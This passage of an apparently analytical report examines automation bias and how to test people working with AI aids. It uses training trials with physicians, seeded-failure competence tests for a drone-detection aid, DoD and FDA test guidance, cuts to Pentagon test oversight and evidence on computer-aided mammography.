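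Explaining automation bias may have failed to reduce omissions because an instruction from the aid prompts people to check it, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid gives no instruction. Knowing that an aid is unreliable was not enough to prevent errors either. In another of Skitka's experiments, students thought the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%) and knew that the gauges were always right. They still followed an average of 3.9 out of six wrong instructions.

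At the second missed fault in Bahner's experiment, the two groups had similar omission rates, 18% and 22%. The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what the other group had learned in training. This is a good reason to stage the first failure in a drill, since operators at an airbase would otherwise have to learn from a drone that got through. But each group had only about a dozen people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

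*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is a fair summary if it means that no course removed the bias, but too strong if it means that training cannot reduce it, since explaining automation bias and practising with failures both reduced particular errors. The review also reports that the problem affects experts as well as beginners.

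Checking can also fail when people look at information without taking it in. Of the 11 people in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but most of those five seem not to have taken the readings in. Similarly, the airbase's logs can show that an operator opened a camera picture, but not that the operator took in what was in it.

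### Two trials with trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The researchers then randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22 and gave one group ChatGPT-4o recommendations altered to contain errors in half the cases. The physicians had 75 minutes, could use conventional resources, and were free to ignore the model. Three doctors who did not know which group a physician belonged to graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

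The 14-point loss in the adjusted average score had a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

The 14-point average loss understates the harm from a wrong recommendation because half of the altered group's cases contained no error. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the model. If the others lost nothing, those who consulted it lost roughly 14/(0.5 × 0.7) = 40 points on the cases with errors.

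So over-reliance survived the course. How much the course helped is a separate matter, and would require a comparison with untrained physicians:

benefit of training = loss from wrong advice without training − loss from wrong advice with training.

The trial measured the loss only among physicians who had taken the course, so it does not show whether the course helped. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on average, the course halved the loss, but if they would have lost 14, it had no effect. A trial could measure the effect by assigning physicians to four groups, one for each combination of training or no training and advice with or without errors.

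A related trial has the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 58 physicians, all trained in AI, to complete cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, in about the same time per case. The paper concludes that AI education is critically needed, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It shows that the model helped trained physicians but does not show whether untrained ones would have gained less.

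This gain of more than 27 points is hard to compare with the result of the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 raised physicians' median score by only two points. Goh's physicians scored 74% without the model, which left much less room for improvement, and the trials used different models and doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* reports that researchers had suggested poor prompting skills as a reason for the small gain in Goh's trial. Training might explain some of the difference between the trials, or none. Even the trained physicians scored 11.5 points below the model working alone.

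### More suspicious or more discerning

A course can make people reject more advice without making them any better at recognising bad advice. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted).

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero.

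Suppose that airbase operators accept 97% of correct flags and 60% of false ones, which gives a d′ of 1.63. After a course on the dangers of AI, they accept 90% of correct flags and 35% of false ones. Over-reliance has fallen sharply, but d′ is almost unchanged at 1.67, so the operators have mostly become more suspicious. They now dismiss 10% of correct flags instead of 3%. If they still miss 60% of the drones that the aid misses, the team's overall miss rate rises from 8.7% to 15%.

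*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who had taken a lesson on using language models with a control group. In a science task, these students were about 15 percentage points less likely than the control group to accept prompts that the researchers had suggested. Most of the difference came from vague prompts, as a teacher would want. But the lesson's effect did not differ significantly between vague and precise prompts, so some of the change may have been general suspicion.

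People's ratings of their own AI literacy do not show whether training made them better at spotting a wrong answer. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training as an exercise. They then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, possibly because both had heard about AI's limitations. A developer could still present the higher literacy score as proof of competence.

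Practice can help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) repeatedly judged whether an AI was right while seeing its stated confidence. This ability, measured as d′, improved over the trials, including when the AI understated its confidence. Participants accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, whereas general suspicion would have reduced acceptance of both.

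Feedback seems to be important. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether language models could talk people out of their answers. Without feedback, models that were consistently wrong changed people's minds in 89% of final trials when people had begun with low confidence, and in 44% when they had begun with high confidence. Reliance fell to about chance (21%) only when people had begun with high confidence and also learned that the model kept misleading them. An airbase operator may never find out whether a dismissed flag was a bird or a drone, so experience on the job may teach little, whereas a drill can supply the answer every time.

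Practising with an AI may also teach the wrong thing. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learned to identify blast cells, a type of immature blood cell, and then practised with AI predictions. Those who saw the AI's original, rather cautious probabilities became more cautious themselves, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy better. However, they became little or no better at telling the cells apart, so the training would have looked successful if only the match between confidence and accuracy had been measured.

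*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that practice works because people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves. It cites three experiments on judging the nutrients in meals, in which people learned from an AI's explanations when the AI made no recommendation, and from a correct explanation that came after their own answer. If the theory is right, airbase trainees should decide whether a flag is false before the instructor tells them. The theory still needs direct tests, particularly of whether the learning lasts.

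### How long training lasts

The early experiments give little information about how long the effects of training last. The students in Skitka's experiment began the test soon after their training. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, people who had met an early failure still checked more thoroughly after four blocks of 30 minutes, opening 97% of the necessary readings on average, against 92% for the others. An effect that lasts two hours is encouraging for a single shift, but an airbase needs to know whether it lasts over months in which the aid is nearly always right.

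Suppose that training cuts the share of false flags that operators accept from 60% to 20%, and that half of the improvement fades every six months. After t months, operators would accept

60% − 40% × 2^(−t/6).

They would accept 40% after six months and 50% after a year. An authority that could tolerate at most 30% would have to retrain them after about two and a half months. These figures are invented, and forgetting may not follow such a smooth curve. A base could estimate its own figures by testing some operators after one month and others after six.

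Drivers and weapon crews may also respond differently from the students and physicians in these experiments. Drivers have seconds to act when a car hands back control, and even those who can explain the car's limits may react too late. A useful trial would randomly assign new owners to practise takeovers in a simulator or to receive only the usual instructions. Months later, researchers would stage a failure without warning and measure how quickly and safely each driver took control. An unannounced drill could test air-defence crews in the same way.

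Such tests should include unfamiliar failures. *Verification Learning Theory* cites research showing that people seldom notice without prompting that a rule they already know applies to a new case. For example, a crew that has practised with birds over the river may not apply what it learned to balloons over the town.

### Training compared with redesign

Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard or block it with a device, and treat training as one of the weaker safeguards. Unlike an interlock, training has to be repeated for each new recruit and has to work on every shift, even when the operator is tired or hurried. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, attribute automation bias to organisations as well as individuals, and a course for operators will not change the organisation or a commander who expects them to obey every flag.

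Redesigns do not always work either. Skitka's experiment tested one alongside training, by adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half the students. The added word had no effect on errors, while the explanation of automation bias did. It appeared on both right and wrong instructions, so it could not help students tell them apart.

The traffic light that Qazi and colleagues added to ChatGPT's recommendations varied from case to case. Their 72 physicians had all received AI training, so the gain of 7.6 percentage points was in addition to any effect of the training. The gain is about half the 14-point drop that wrong advice caused among physicians in the 2025 trial, but the two trials used different models, so this comparison is rough. Neither trial compared the traffic light with more training.

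Another approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that force people to think, including this one, and found less over-reliance than with ordinary explanations. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Later evidence is less clear. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their diagnosis first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's first. But the AI alone scored higher than either group, so deferring to it would usually have raised a clinician's score. A fair test of this approach would report results separately for the cases in which the AI was wrong.

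*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports separately how often people followed right advice from an AI and how often they overrode wrong advice. With the simpler of two interfaces, they followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With the richer one, the rates were 77.4% and 35.4%. The corresponding values of d′, which measures how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, are about 0.31 and 0.38, both low. The richer interface mainly made people more willing to follow the AI, much as a frightening lecture might make them less willing.

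Unlike a training course, a design can also respond to the operator's state. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an interface that adds an explanation supporting the AI's advice when the user's trust is low, and makes the user wait 15 seconds before deciding. That delay would be reasonable for many medical decisions but could be too long when a drone is close to the base.

The best argument for training is that a system cannot warn operators about all of its own limits. The drone aid cannot put a warning beside a drone it has not detected. If engineers know that it misses small, low drones over cluttered ground and cannot yet correct this, they have to tell the operators where to look. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a benchmark score means little to most users and recommends simpler summaries of how a system is likely to perform. A crew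 can act on "it misses four in ten small drones near the treeline" but not on "it detects 90% of drones".

This argument does not justify training operators to compensate for a fault that engineers could fix. For each limit that operators must remember, an authority could reasonably ask the developer why the design cannot remove it, display it or keep the system out of situations where it matters.

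### What competence evidence should contain

A competence test should include seeded failures, which are errors the test team inserts without telling the operator when. The test needs several kinds of failure, because practice with one kind may not help with another.

| Event in the test | Correct response | What a wrong response reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The aid flags a bird or a friendly drone | Reject the flag | Commission error |
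| A hostile drone appears without a flag | Find it and order jamming | Omission error |
| The aid correctly flags a hostile drone | Order jamming in time | Under-reliance, or a slow decision |

Including correct flags in the test prevents an operator from passing by rejecting everything. In at least part of the test, correct flags should far outnumber errors, as they would in service. The seeded errors should differ from those used in training, because otherwise operators may pass by remembering them.

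The pass mark depends on how many seeded errors the test contains. Suppose a competent operator rejects 90% of false flags and an incompetent one rejects 60%. With ten false flags and a pass mark of eight, 93% of competent operators would pass, but so would 17% of incompetent ones. With twenty false flags and a pass mark of 16, the figures are 96% and 5%. On the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure, the weight of a pass as evidence of competence rises from about 0.70 to 0.90. This calculation assumes that the flags are independent, which would not hold if they all showed the same object.

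Proving that one operator rarely dismisses correct flags takes longer. By the 3/n rule, 100 correct flags with none wrongly dismissed would put the rate below about 3%. But an operator whose true rate is only 1% would have a 63% chance of dismissing at least one of the 100 and so failing. It makes more sense to set a looser limit for individuals and estimate the low rate from the whole crew's results, allowing for differences between its members.

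Each result should include the software version, the date and the operator's recent experience with the aid. Operators returning from several months away should retake the test before working a shift. After an update, the retest should focus on cases where the old and new versions behave differently.

The authority should also look at failures across the crew. More practice may solve the problem if one operator fails, but if most of a trained crew accept the same false flag, the authority has reason to examine the display before ordering another course.

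## Testing before release with representative operators

A competence test shows whether one operator can use a system correctly. Before releasing the system, an authority also needs an operational test, which shows how crews, equipment and procedures perform together on the job. The National Academies say such tests focus on tactics and operating concepts. For the airbase's drone-detection aid, those would include who searches the sky, who may order jamming and how one shift hands over to the next.

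*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the US Department of Defense should run operational tests of AI-enabled systems. Testers must identify the job that the machine and its operators have to do together, and what might prevent them from doing it. They then evaluate, among other things, whether users can predict the machine's actions, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It would therefore cover the drone aid, but not a chatbot that advised the base commander.

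### Running the test

The test team first writes down the use it is testing, which here is the defence of one airbase by its own air-defence crews, by day and night, with version 3 of the software. It should also decide before testing which results would justify release, because a team that has already seen the results may be tempted to call them good enough.

Operators may later use a system in ways nobody planned. In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to hit static targets such as buildings, which operators later adapted to hit moving vehicles. The test team could ask crews what else they might use the drone aid for, such as watching the perimeter for intruders, and then either test each use or exclude it from the permission.

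Next, the team recruits the participants. In its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense relays advice to assess training with representative military users rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, which are hand-picked teams that are better than most. A commander who wants the system approved has a reason to send the best people. The test team can avoid this by drawing names at random from the roster. If 20 of the base's 60 operators have served there for less than six months, a crew of longer-serving operators would provide no evidence about a third of the people who will use the aid.

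Participants should then take the course that real users will take, with the same instructors and the same number of hours. If new operators usually wait three weeks between the course and their first shift, participants should wait three weeks too, since they may forget some of what they learned. The instructors should not know which AI errors the test will contain, or they may unintentionally teach the answers. The manual has a similar rule for machines, under which testers keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see.

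For the tasks, the team can combine a few real drones with simulated ones that appear on the operators' normal screens. The military calls this "live, virtual and constructive" testing, and the manual recommends it for rare and dangerous conditions. The jammer stays disconnected. As in the competence test, the team includes false flags and unflagged drones, modelled on mistakes the aid made in technical tests.

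A simple design could use 12 crews and vary three things: whether it is day or night, whether the screen shows two or six flags, and whether the crew has settled in or just taken over. Each crew works in all eight resulting conditions, but the order differs between crews so that tiredness or practice isn't mistaken for an effect of whichever condition came last. The team can add a harder trial with twenty flags, and some free play in which people acting as attackers choose their own tactics.

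The operator's role affects what testers need to watch. When a person approves each action, the Department of Defense advises testers to focus on whether the interface communicates the machine's recommendation well enough for an informed decision. If the person only supervises, testers should check that the machine detects anomalies and raises an alert, and that the person responds effectively. The airbase operator does both. Supervision is harder to test because the aid raises no alert for a drone it has missed, so testers have to know where every drone was and compare that with where the operator was looking.

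The team records several kinds of information about each event and links them to the result. The record of one missed drone might look like this.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Mission result | A hostile drone reached the runway, and nobody ordered jamming |
| Machine's output | No flag, although the drone was visible on camera |
| Operator's behaviour | Did not look at the treeline during the last four minutes |
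| Survey straight afterwards | Workload 3 out of 10, confidence that the sky was clear 9 out of 10 |
| Interview after the session | "The last shift said there was nothing over there" |

Suppose each of the 12 crews meets two unflagged drones in each of the eight conditions, for a total of 96 after a shift change and 96 at other times. Settled crews find 43 of their 96 (45%), and crews that have just taken over find 19 (20%). If the aid misses 10% of drones and operators dismiss 3% of its correct flags, the crew and aid together would miss about 8.2% of drones when the crew is settled and 10.7% after a handover. If 11 of the 12 crews did worse after a handover, one bad crew could not explain the difference. If handovers had no effect, a result at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about once in 300 tests.

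The interviews may then suggest a cause, such as outgoing operators describing the tracks on the screen but not mentioning where the aid has been performing poorly. The base could add this information to the handover briefing and repeat the test with new crews, because the first 12 now know where the drones were. It should also check whether the longer briefing delays the response to ordinary flags.

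Testing continues after release. Under the manual, programme managers must set criteria that trigger further tests once a system is in service, and test plans must identify how the system's performance has changed since earlier tests. Testers also help make it possible to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if serious problems appear. If the airbase returned to version 3, it would also have to tell the crews, because they may have adjusted to version 4.

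### Thirteen things to measure about people

In April 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued a guide to testing human-systems integration, which is how well a system suits the people who use it. According to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, the office divided the subject into 13 concepts. It grouped them by the stages of the "OODA loop", US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act.

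| Stage | Concept | What testers should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Whether operators understand the system well enough to predict what it will do |
| | Boundary awareness | Whether operators know the system's limits |
| | Situational awareness | What operators know about their surroundings, beyond what they report themselves |
| | Objectivity of information | Whether the information is accurate and certain enough for operators' needs |
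| | Utility of information | Whether the information helps operators complete their tasks |
| | Interpretability of information | Whether operators can understand it during realistic surges of work |
| | Explainable AI | How explanations affect operators' decisions and mission performance |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Whether operators' trust matches the system's performance across conditions |
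| | Emergence | What unplanned behaviour arises when people and machines act freely |
| | Workload | How busy operators are in normal and abnormal conditions |
| Act | Function allocation | Which tasks belong to the machine and which to people |
| | Usability | How easily and effectively people can use the parts and the whole |
| | Training quality | How well the course prepares representative operators |

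Operators can miss the same drone because of failures at different stages, and these failures need different remedies. An operator who does not know that the aid misses small drones near the treeline lacks boundary awareness, which a lesson might fix. An operator who knows this but is too busy with six flags to look there has a workload problem, and a colleague would help more than another lesson.

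For these concepts the CDAO listed three kinds of measurement: behavioural tests and benchmarks, surveys, and interviews. They are worth combining because people who give similar answers about trust can behave very differently, as the comparison of West Point cadets with the public showed. Behaviour can also mislead. Two operators may both reject a false flag, one because the camera showed a bird and the other because the aid had been wrong all evening, and the second might also reject a correct flag for the next real drone.

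The Department of Defense similarly says that tests of the machine can cover so few of the possible situations that good results alone are not enough, and that testers also need to know whether the machine made its decisions for valid reasons. Interviews can provide some of this information about operators. Operators may forget their reasons or invent better ones, but testers can compare their answers with the recordings.

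When a team combines these methods, the timing of questions matters. If testers ask after the first trial why nobody checked the treeline, everyone will check it in the second. Testers could instead ask neutral questions after each trial, such as how busy the operator felt, and leave questions about particular drones to the end.

Situational awareness is expensive to measure properly. One established method is to pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask operators where everything is. The CDAO wanted testers to go beyond self-report, but advised them not to promise such measurements in a test plan unless they would have the resources. The advice is sensible, but it lets a poorly funded programme leave out evidence that an assurance case may need.

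### Testing people and machines as a team

The February 2025 guidebook also proposes three aspects of teamwork to measure. "Team perspective" is the combined picture that people and machines have of the situation. "Cooperative behaviour" is how they pass tasks and control to each other. "Resourcing" covers what each needs to keep working, such as electrical power or human attention. The guidebook's example of cooperation is a person and an AI-managed sensor watching a large area. Testers need to know whether the two share the area or divide it, and who decides when the division changes.

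Testing with representative operators would expose a gap in the airbase's procedures if the crew assumed that the aid covered the treeline while its developers assumed that the crew was watching it. Testers could compare each operator's account of who was watching where with the areas the aid could cover. The guidebook calls instruments that measure where attention is focused "essential", and an eye tracker would be one example.

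The September 2025 guidebook recommends supplementing questionnaires about what users think with measures of situational awareness, communication and clarity of roles, and of how performance changes when operators are stressed, overloaded or tired. At the airbase, this would be a reason to run the night trials at night rather than in a darkened room during the day, with people who have already worked several hours.

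Both guidebooks describe their methods as unfinished. In February 2025 the Department of Defense said that measures of human-machine teaming were "still evolving" and that researchers had done little to establish how each teammate's resources affect the team. The CDAO had no ready-made measures for emergence or explainable AI and thought several other concepts needed new survey scales. In September the Department of Defense said that its models and measures were not yet comprehensive or mature. Existing assessments relied on single-use test cases that did not account for people and machines working as partners, and familiar measures such as reaction time might miss important parts of performance. The recommended methods also assume that people respond fairly predictably, which may not be true under stress.

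These gaps affect the main results less than they affect what testers can infer from them. Testers can count missed drones, late orders and wrongly jammed aircraft without a mature theory of teamwork, but they lack a reliable way to predict performance in conditions they did not test. An authority should therefore be slow to extend permission from a quiet inland base to a busy coastal one, even if the aid detects drones equally well at both.

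### How medical devices compare

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more settled procedure for medical devices. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), a revision of 2016 guidance, advises manufacturers on making devices safe and effective for their intended users, uses and surroundings. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the revision does not fundamentally change what the FDA expects of validation tests. Another consultancy, Research Collective, says that under the unchanged framework manufacturers identify hazards that arise from use, improve the interface during development, control the risks and validate the final design.

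The validation test focuses on critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. Manufacturers group users by differences that affect use, and usually test at least 15 people from each group. An AI tool that reads heart tracings for both paramedics and cardiologists would therefore need at least 30 participants. As in a military test, participants' training should resemble what real users will receive.

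In testing for the FDA, company staff and prominent specialists pose the golden-crew problem. Emergo by UL advises manufacturers to exclude both because they are rarely typical users. Employees may take part only in unusual cases, such as when the manufacturer's own representatives are the only people who will ever install the device. Participants must also normally live in the United States.

A test with 15 people is enough to reveal common problems. If a screen confuses half of all users, it will almost certainly confuse at least one of the 15. A problem that affects one user in ten will appear with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, but one that affects one user in a hundred will appear only 14% of the time. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%, with 95% confidence. The test is therefore better at finding faults in an interface than at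 showing that errors are rare, so manufacturers investigate the cause of each serious error rather than relying on a pass rate.

For AI, the value of the test depends heavily on which tasks the manufacturer lists as critical. If the only relevant task is "read the tool's result", 15 paramedics could pass without the tool ever being wrong. Adding "notice that the tool has labelled a heart attack as normal" means the test needs seeded failures, which makes it more like the airbase trial. An airbase could also use the smaller test, because 15 operators could expose an ambiguous symbol in a few days, long before 12 trained crews were available for a full test.

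Manufacturers submit the results to the FDA. A second guidance document, on what human factors information to include in marketing submissions, became final on 29 May 2026, and the FDA planned to apply it from 1 August. The medical guidance is newer than the Pentagon's manual, and it is clearer how test results lead to a decision. But the medical procedure would still need a much larger trial to support a claim about how often users accept wrong advice.

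### Published results and their removal

Public evidence about how American crews perform in operational tests comes largely from the annual reports of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In the early 2010s, DOT&E repeatedly found that training had not prepared Patriot air-defence operators for complex engagements. These results come from soldiers in realistic tests and are a warning about any air-defence system that leaves the hardest cases to its crew, although Patriot uses older automation and does not show how people handle machine learning. When the same problem appears in successive tests, an authority also has reason to ask whether the system demands more of its operators than training can provide.

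DOT&E pulled all its public reports from its website in August 2026, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested the removal in a letter, saying the office existed partly to provide transparency about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons. The Pentagon called the removal a proactive measure to strengthen operational security, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that now hosts copies of the reports.

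The security argument has some merit, because an enemy who read that crews miss most unflagged drones after a shift change would know when to attack. But the office could report that crews needed better handovers without giving times or numbers. The removal also protected little at first. POGO found on 17 August that only the links were gone and the annual reports were still on the Pentagon's website.

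### The dispute over speed

DOT&E oversees operational tests, which the armed services' own test agencies generally run. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its workforce and eliminate functions that duplicated others or that the law did not require. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year.

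The office's workload fell too, but by less. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that 173 weapons were on the oversight list in May 2025 and that the office later removed 90. That would leave 83 weapons for 30 civilian posts, or about 2.8 each, compared with 1.4 before. Some of the 90 programmes had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Senator Warren's office instead counts 94 programmes removed from a list of 251.

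The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the changes in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). As quoted by Senator Warren's office (2026), GAO found that the changes had reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight and increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Breaking Defense adds that gaps had emerged in expertise on subjects such as electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The finding about shortfalls is a judgement about risk, and undocumented shortfalls are hard to count. For the airbase, the danger is that fewer independent people would ask who chose the crews or whether the aid had ever been wrong during the test.

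Faster programmes may also escape scrutiny. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active efforts on a route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Scanlon reports that the office's staff feared the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

Hegseth said the cuts followed a "comprehensive internal review". Senator Warren's office says the Pentagon refused to release the estimated savings or any study justifying the cuts. Without such a study, outsiders cannot tell whether the lost posts duplicated work done elsewhere.

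The case for speed doesn't depend on those cuts. GAO itself has found that earlier reforms failed to end the Pentagon's slow, linear way of developing weapons. In November 2025 the department adopted a new acquisition strategy to deliver weapons rapidly. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. An opponent's drones may also change faster than a long test programme can follow, so a carefully tested aid could be out of date when it arrives.

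Supporters of early fielding can also cite the test guides. The CDAO advised testers to put AI in front of operational users "early and often" and to keep evaluating it, and its users, after release. Crews working real shifts may find problems that test teams did not anticipate. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether users need to depend on a system to try it. A base could run a new drone aid alongside its existing defences for a few weeks, giving developers feedback from real users while limiting the harm from a hidden fault.

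An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose one hostile drone approaches the base each week. Operators miss 20% of drones without the aid and normally miss 8.7% with it. There is a one-in-five chance that an undiscovered fault in how the operators and the aid work together raises the miss rate with the aid to 25%. The base can fix the fault as soon as someone discovers it.

During an eight-week test the aid is out of use, so about 0.9 more drones get through than with a working aid. Fielding the aid immediately lets through no extra drones if it has no fault. If it has one, an extra 0.163 drones a week get through until somebody notices. With a one-in-five chance of a fault, the expected number is 0.033 a week. At that rate, the two options let through the same number of drones after about 28 weeks, so testing first is better only if a fault would otherwise go unnoticed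 for longer than that.

They might not notice sooner, because in 28 weeks a faulty team would miss about seven drones and a sound one two or three, and some of those drones might come and go without anyone learning of them. A test with seeded failures could expose the same fault in days. The calculation leaves out friendly aircraft, and if the fault also led crews to jam them, the case for testing would be stronger. But each week of delay would do seven times as much harm at a base under daily attack, though its crews would also discover faults sooner. This favours short tests aimed at the most likely human failures over either skipping tests or holding a system back until every question is answered.

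By December 2026 the Pentagon was still moving towards faster adoption of AI, while its oversight offices were short of staff or under review. GAO reported that in June DOT&E was analysing its own workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February. President Trump had the CDAO, which had issued the guide with the 13 concepts, rebranded as the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts wanted the new office to publish more about its work, as the CDAO had done.

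The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists near-term deadlines for nominating a commander, consulting Congress on legal powers and instructing the armed services on careers in robotics, but none for testing. The careers instruction, due by 4 December 2026, also matters for testing because a test team can only guess who its representative operators should be until the services decide who will operate these machines and what training they will have.

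## Evidence from systems in routine use

An operational test lasts for days or weeks, but a system may stay in service for years. During a test, operators know they are being scored and may check flags more carefully than on an ordinary night. After the test, attackers buy different drones and developers update the software. Operators' habits also change, but more slowly. A newly trained crew may search the whole sky, then stop after six months in which the aid was nearly always right. A crew may also improve as it learns where the aid tends to fail. An authority can detect these changes only by collecting evidence while the system is in use.

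Breast screening is a good source of evidence from systems in routine use because cancer registries eventually record which women had cancer, whatever the radiologist decided.

### Computer-aided detection after approval

In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), the early studies supporting CAD took place in laboratories and measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. In 2001 American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

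In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, CAD made radiologists more willing to recall women but hardly any better at telling who had cancer. The 19 radiologists reviewed old mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom later turned out to have cancer despite a negative screening result. With CAD, the radiologists recalled the women with cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. d′, a measure of how well their recalls distinguished women with cancer from those without, was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it.

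These changes can look like an improvement in a laboratory study where a quarter of the cases are cancers. Among 2,000 women, ten of whom have cancers as hard to see as those in the study, the same changes would mean about one more cancer found and about 140 more healthy women sent for tests.

Lehman and colleagues studied computer-aided detection (CAD) in routine US practice, using about 626,000 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, roughly four-fifths of them with CAD. The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, not a statistically significant difference, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience with CAD does not explain it.

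The recall rate did not rise either (8.7% with CAD, 9.1% without). Lehman and colleagues point out that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, and that radiologists have to dismiss nearly all of those marks to keep false alarms acceptable. If the laboratory gain came mostly from recalling more women, it would disappear in clinics where radiologists could not do so. This explanation fits both studies' results, but neither tested it.

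CAD may also have done harm. The 107 radiologists who used it only some of the time caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. They may have used CAD for harder mammograms, and Lehman and colleagues urge caution because the result comes from a subgroup.

Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago had argued earlier that most evaluations of CAD were invalid and that well-run ones showed a modest benefit (AuntMinnie, 2011). He thought users could hope to find cancers earlier but should not expect a higher detection rate. A cancer found a year early is missing from the next year's count, so the rate could stay flat even if CAD helped. If CAD did help, fewer cancers should come to light between screening rounds. In Lehman's data there were 0.76 of these "interval cancers" per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without it, which gives no sign of a benefit.

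Another possible cause is the laboratory setting. Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared nine experienced radiologists' decisions in the clinic with their decisions about the same mammograms in an experiment. The radiologists performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic. This is a good reason not to treat laboratory scores as forecasts, but better performance in the clinic does not by itself explain why CAD was disappointing there. It would help explain this if radiologists reading unaided were less careful in the laboratory and so left more for the software to catch.

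Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a closer match between tests and practice. Ten expert readers' test decisions agreed with their own earlier clinical reports at 0.69 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five other experts read one test set twice, and their two readings agreed at 0.77. The ten readers also tended to do slightly better in the test than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured the clinic because readers there had computer-aided diagnosis or extra images that the tests lacked. Because studies disagree on whether readers do better in the test or the clinic, a developer has no standard correction to apply to a laboratory score.

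### The Swedish trial

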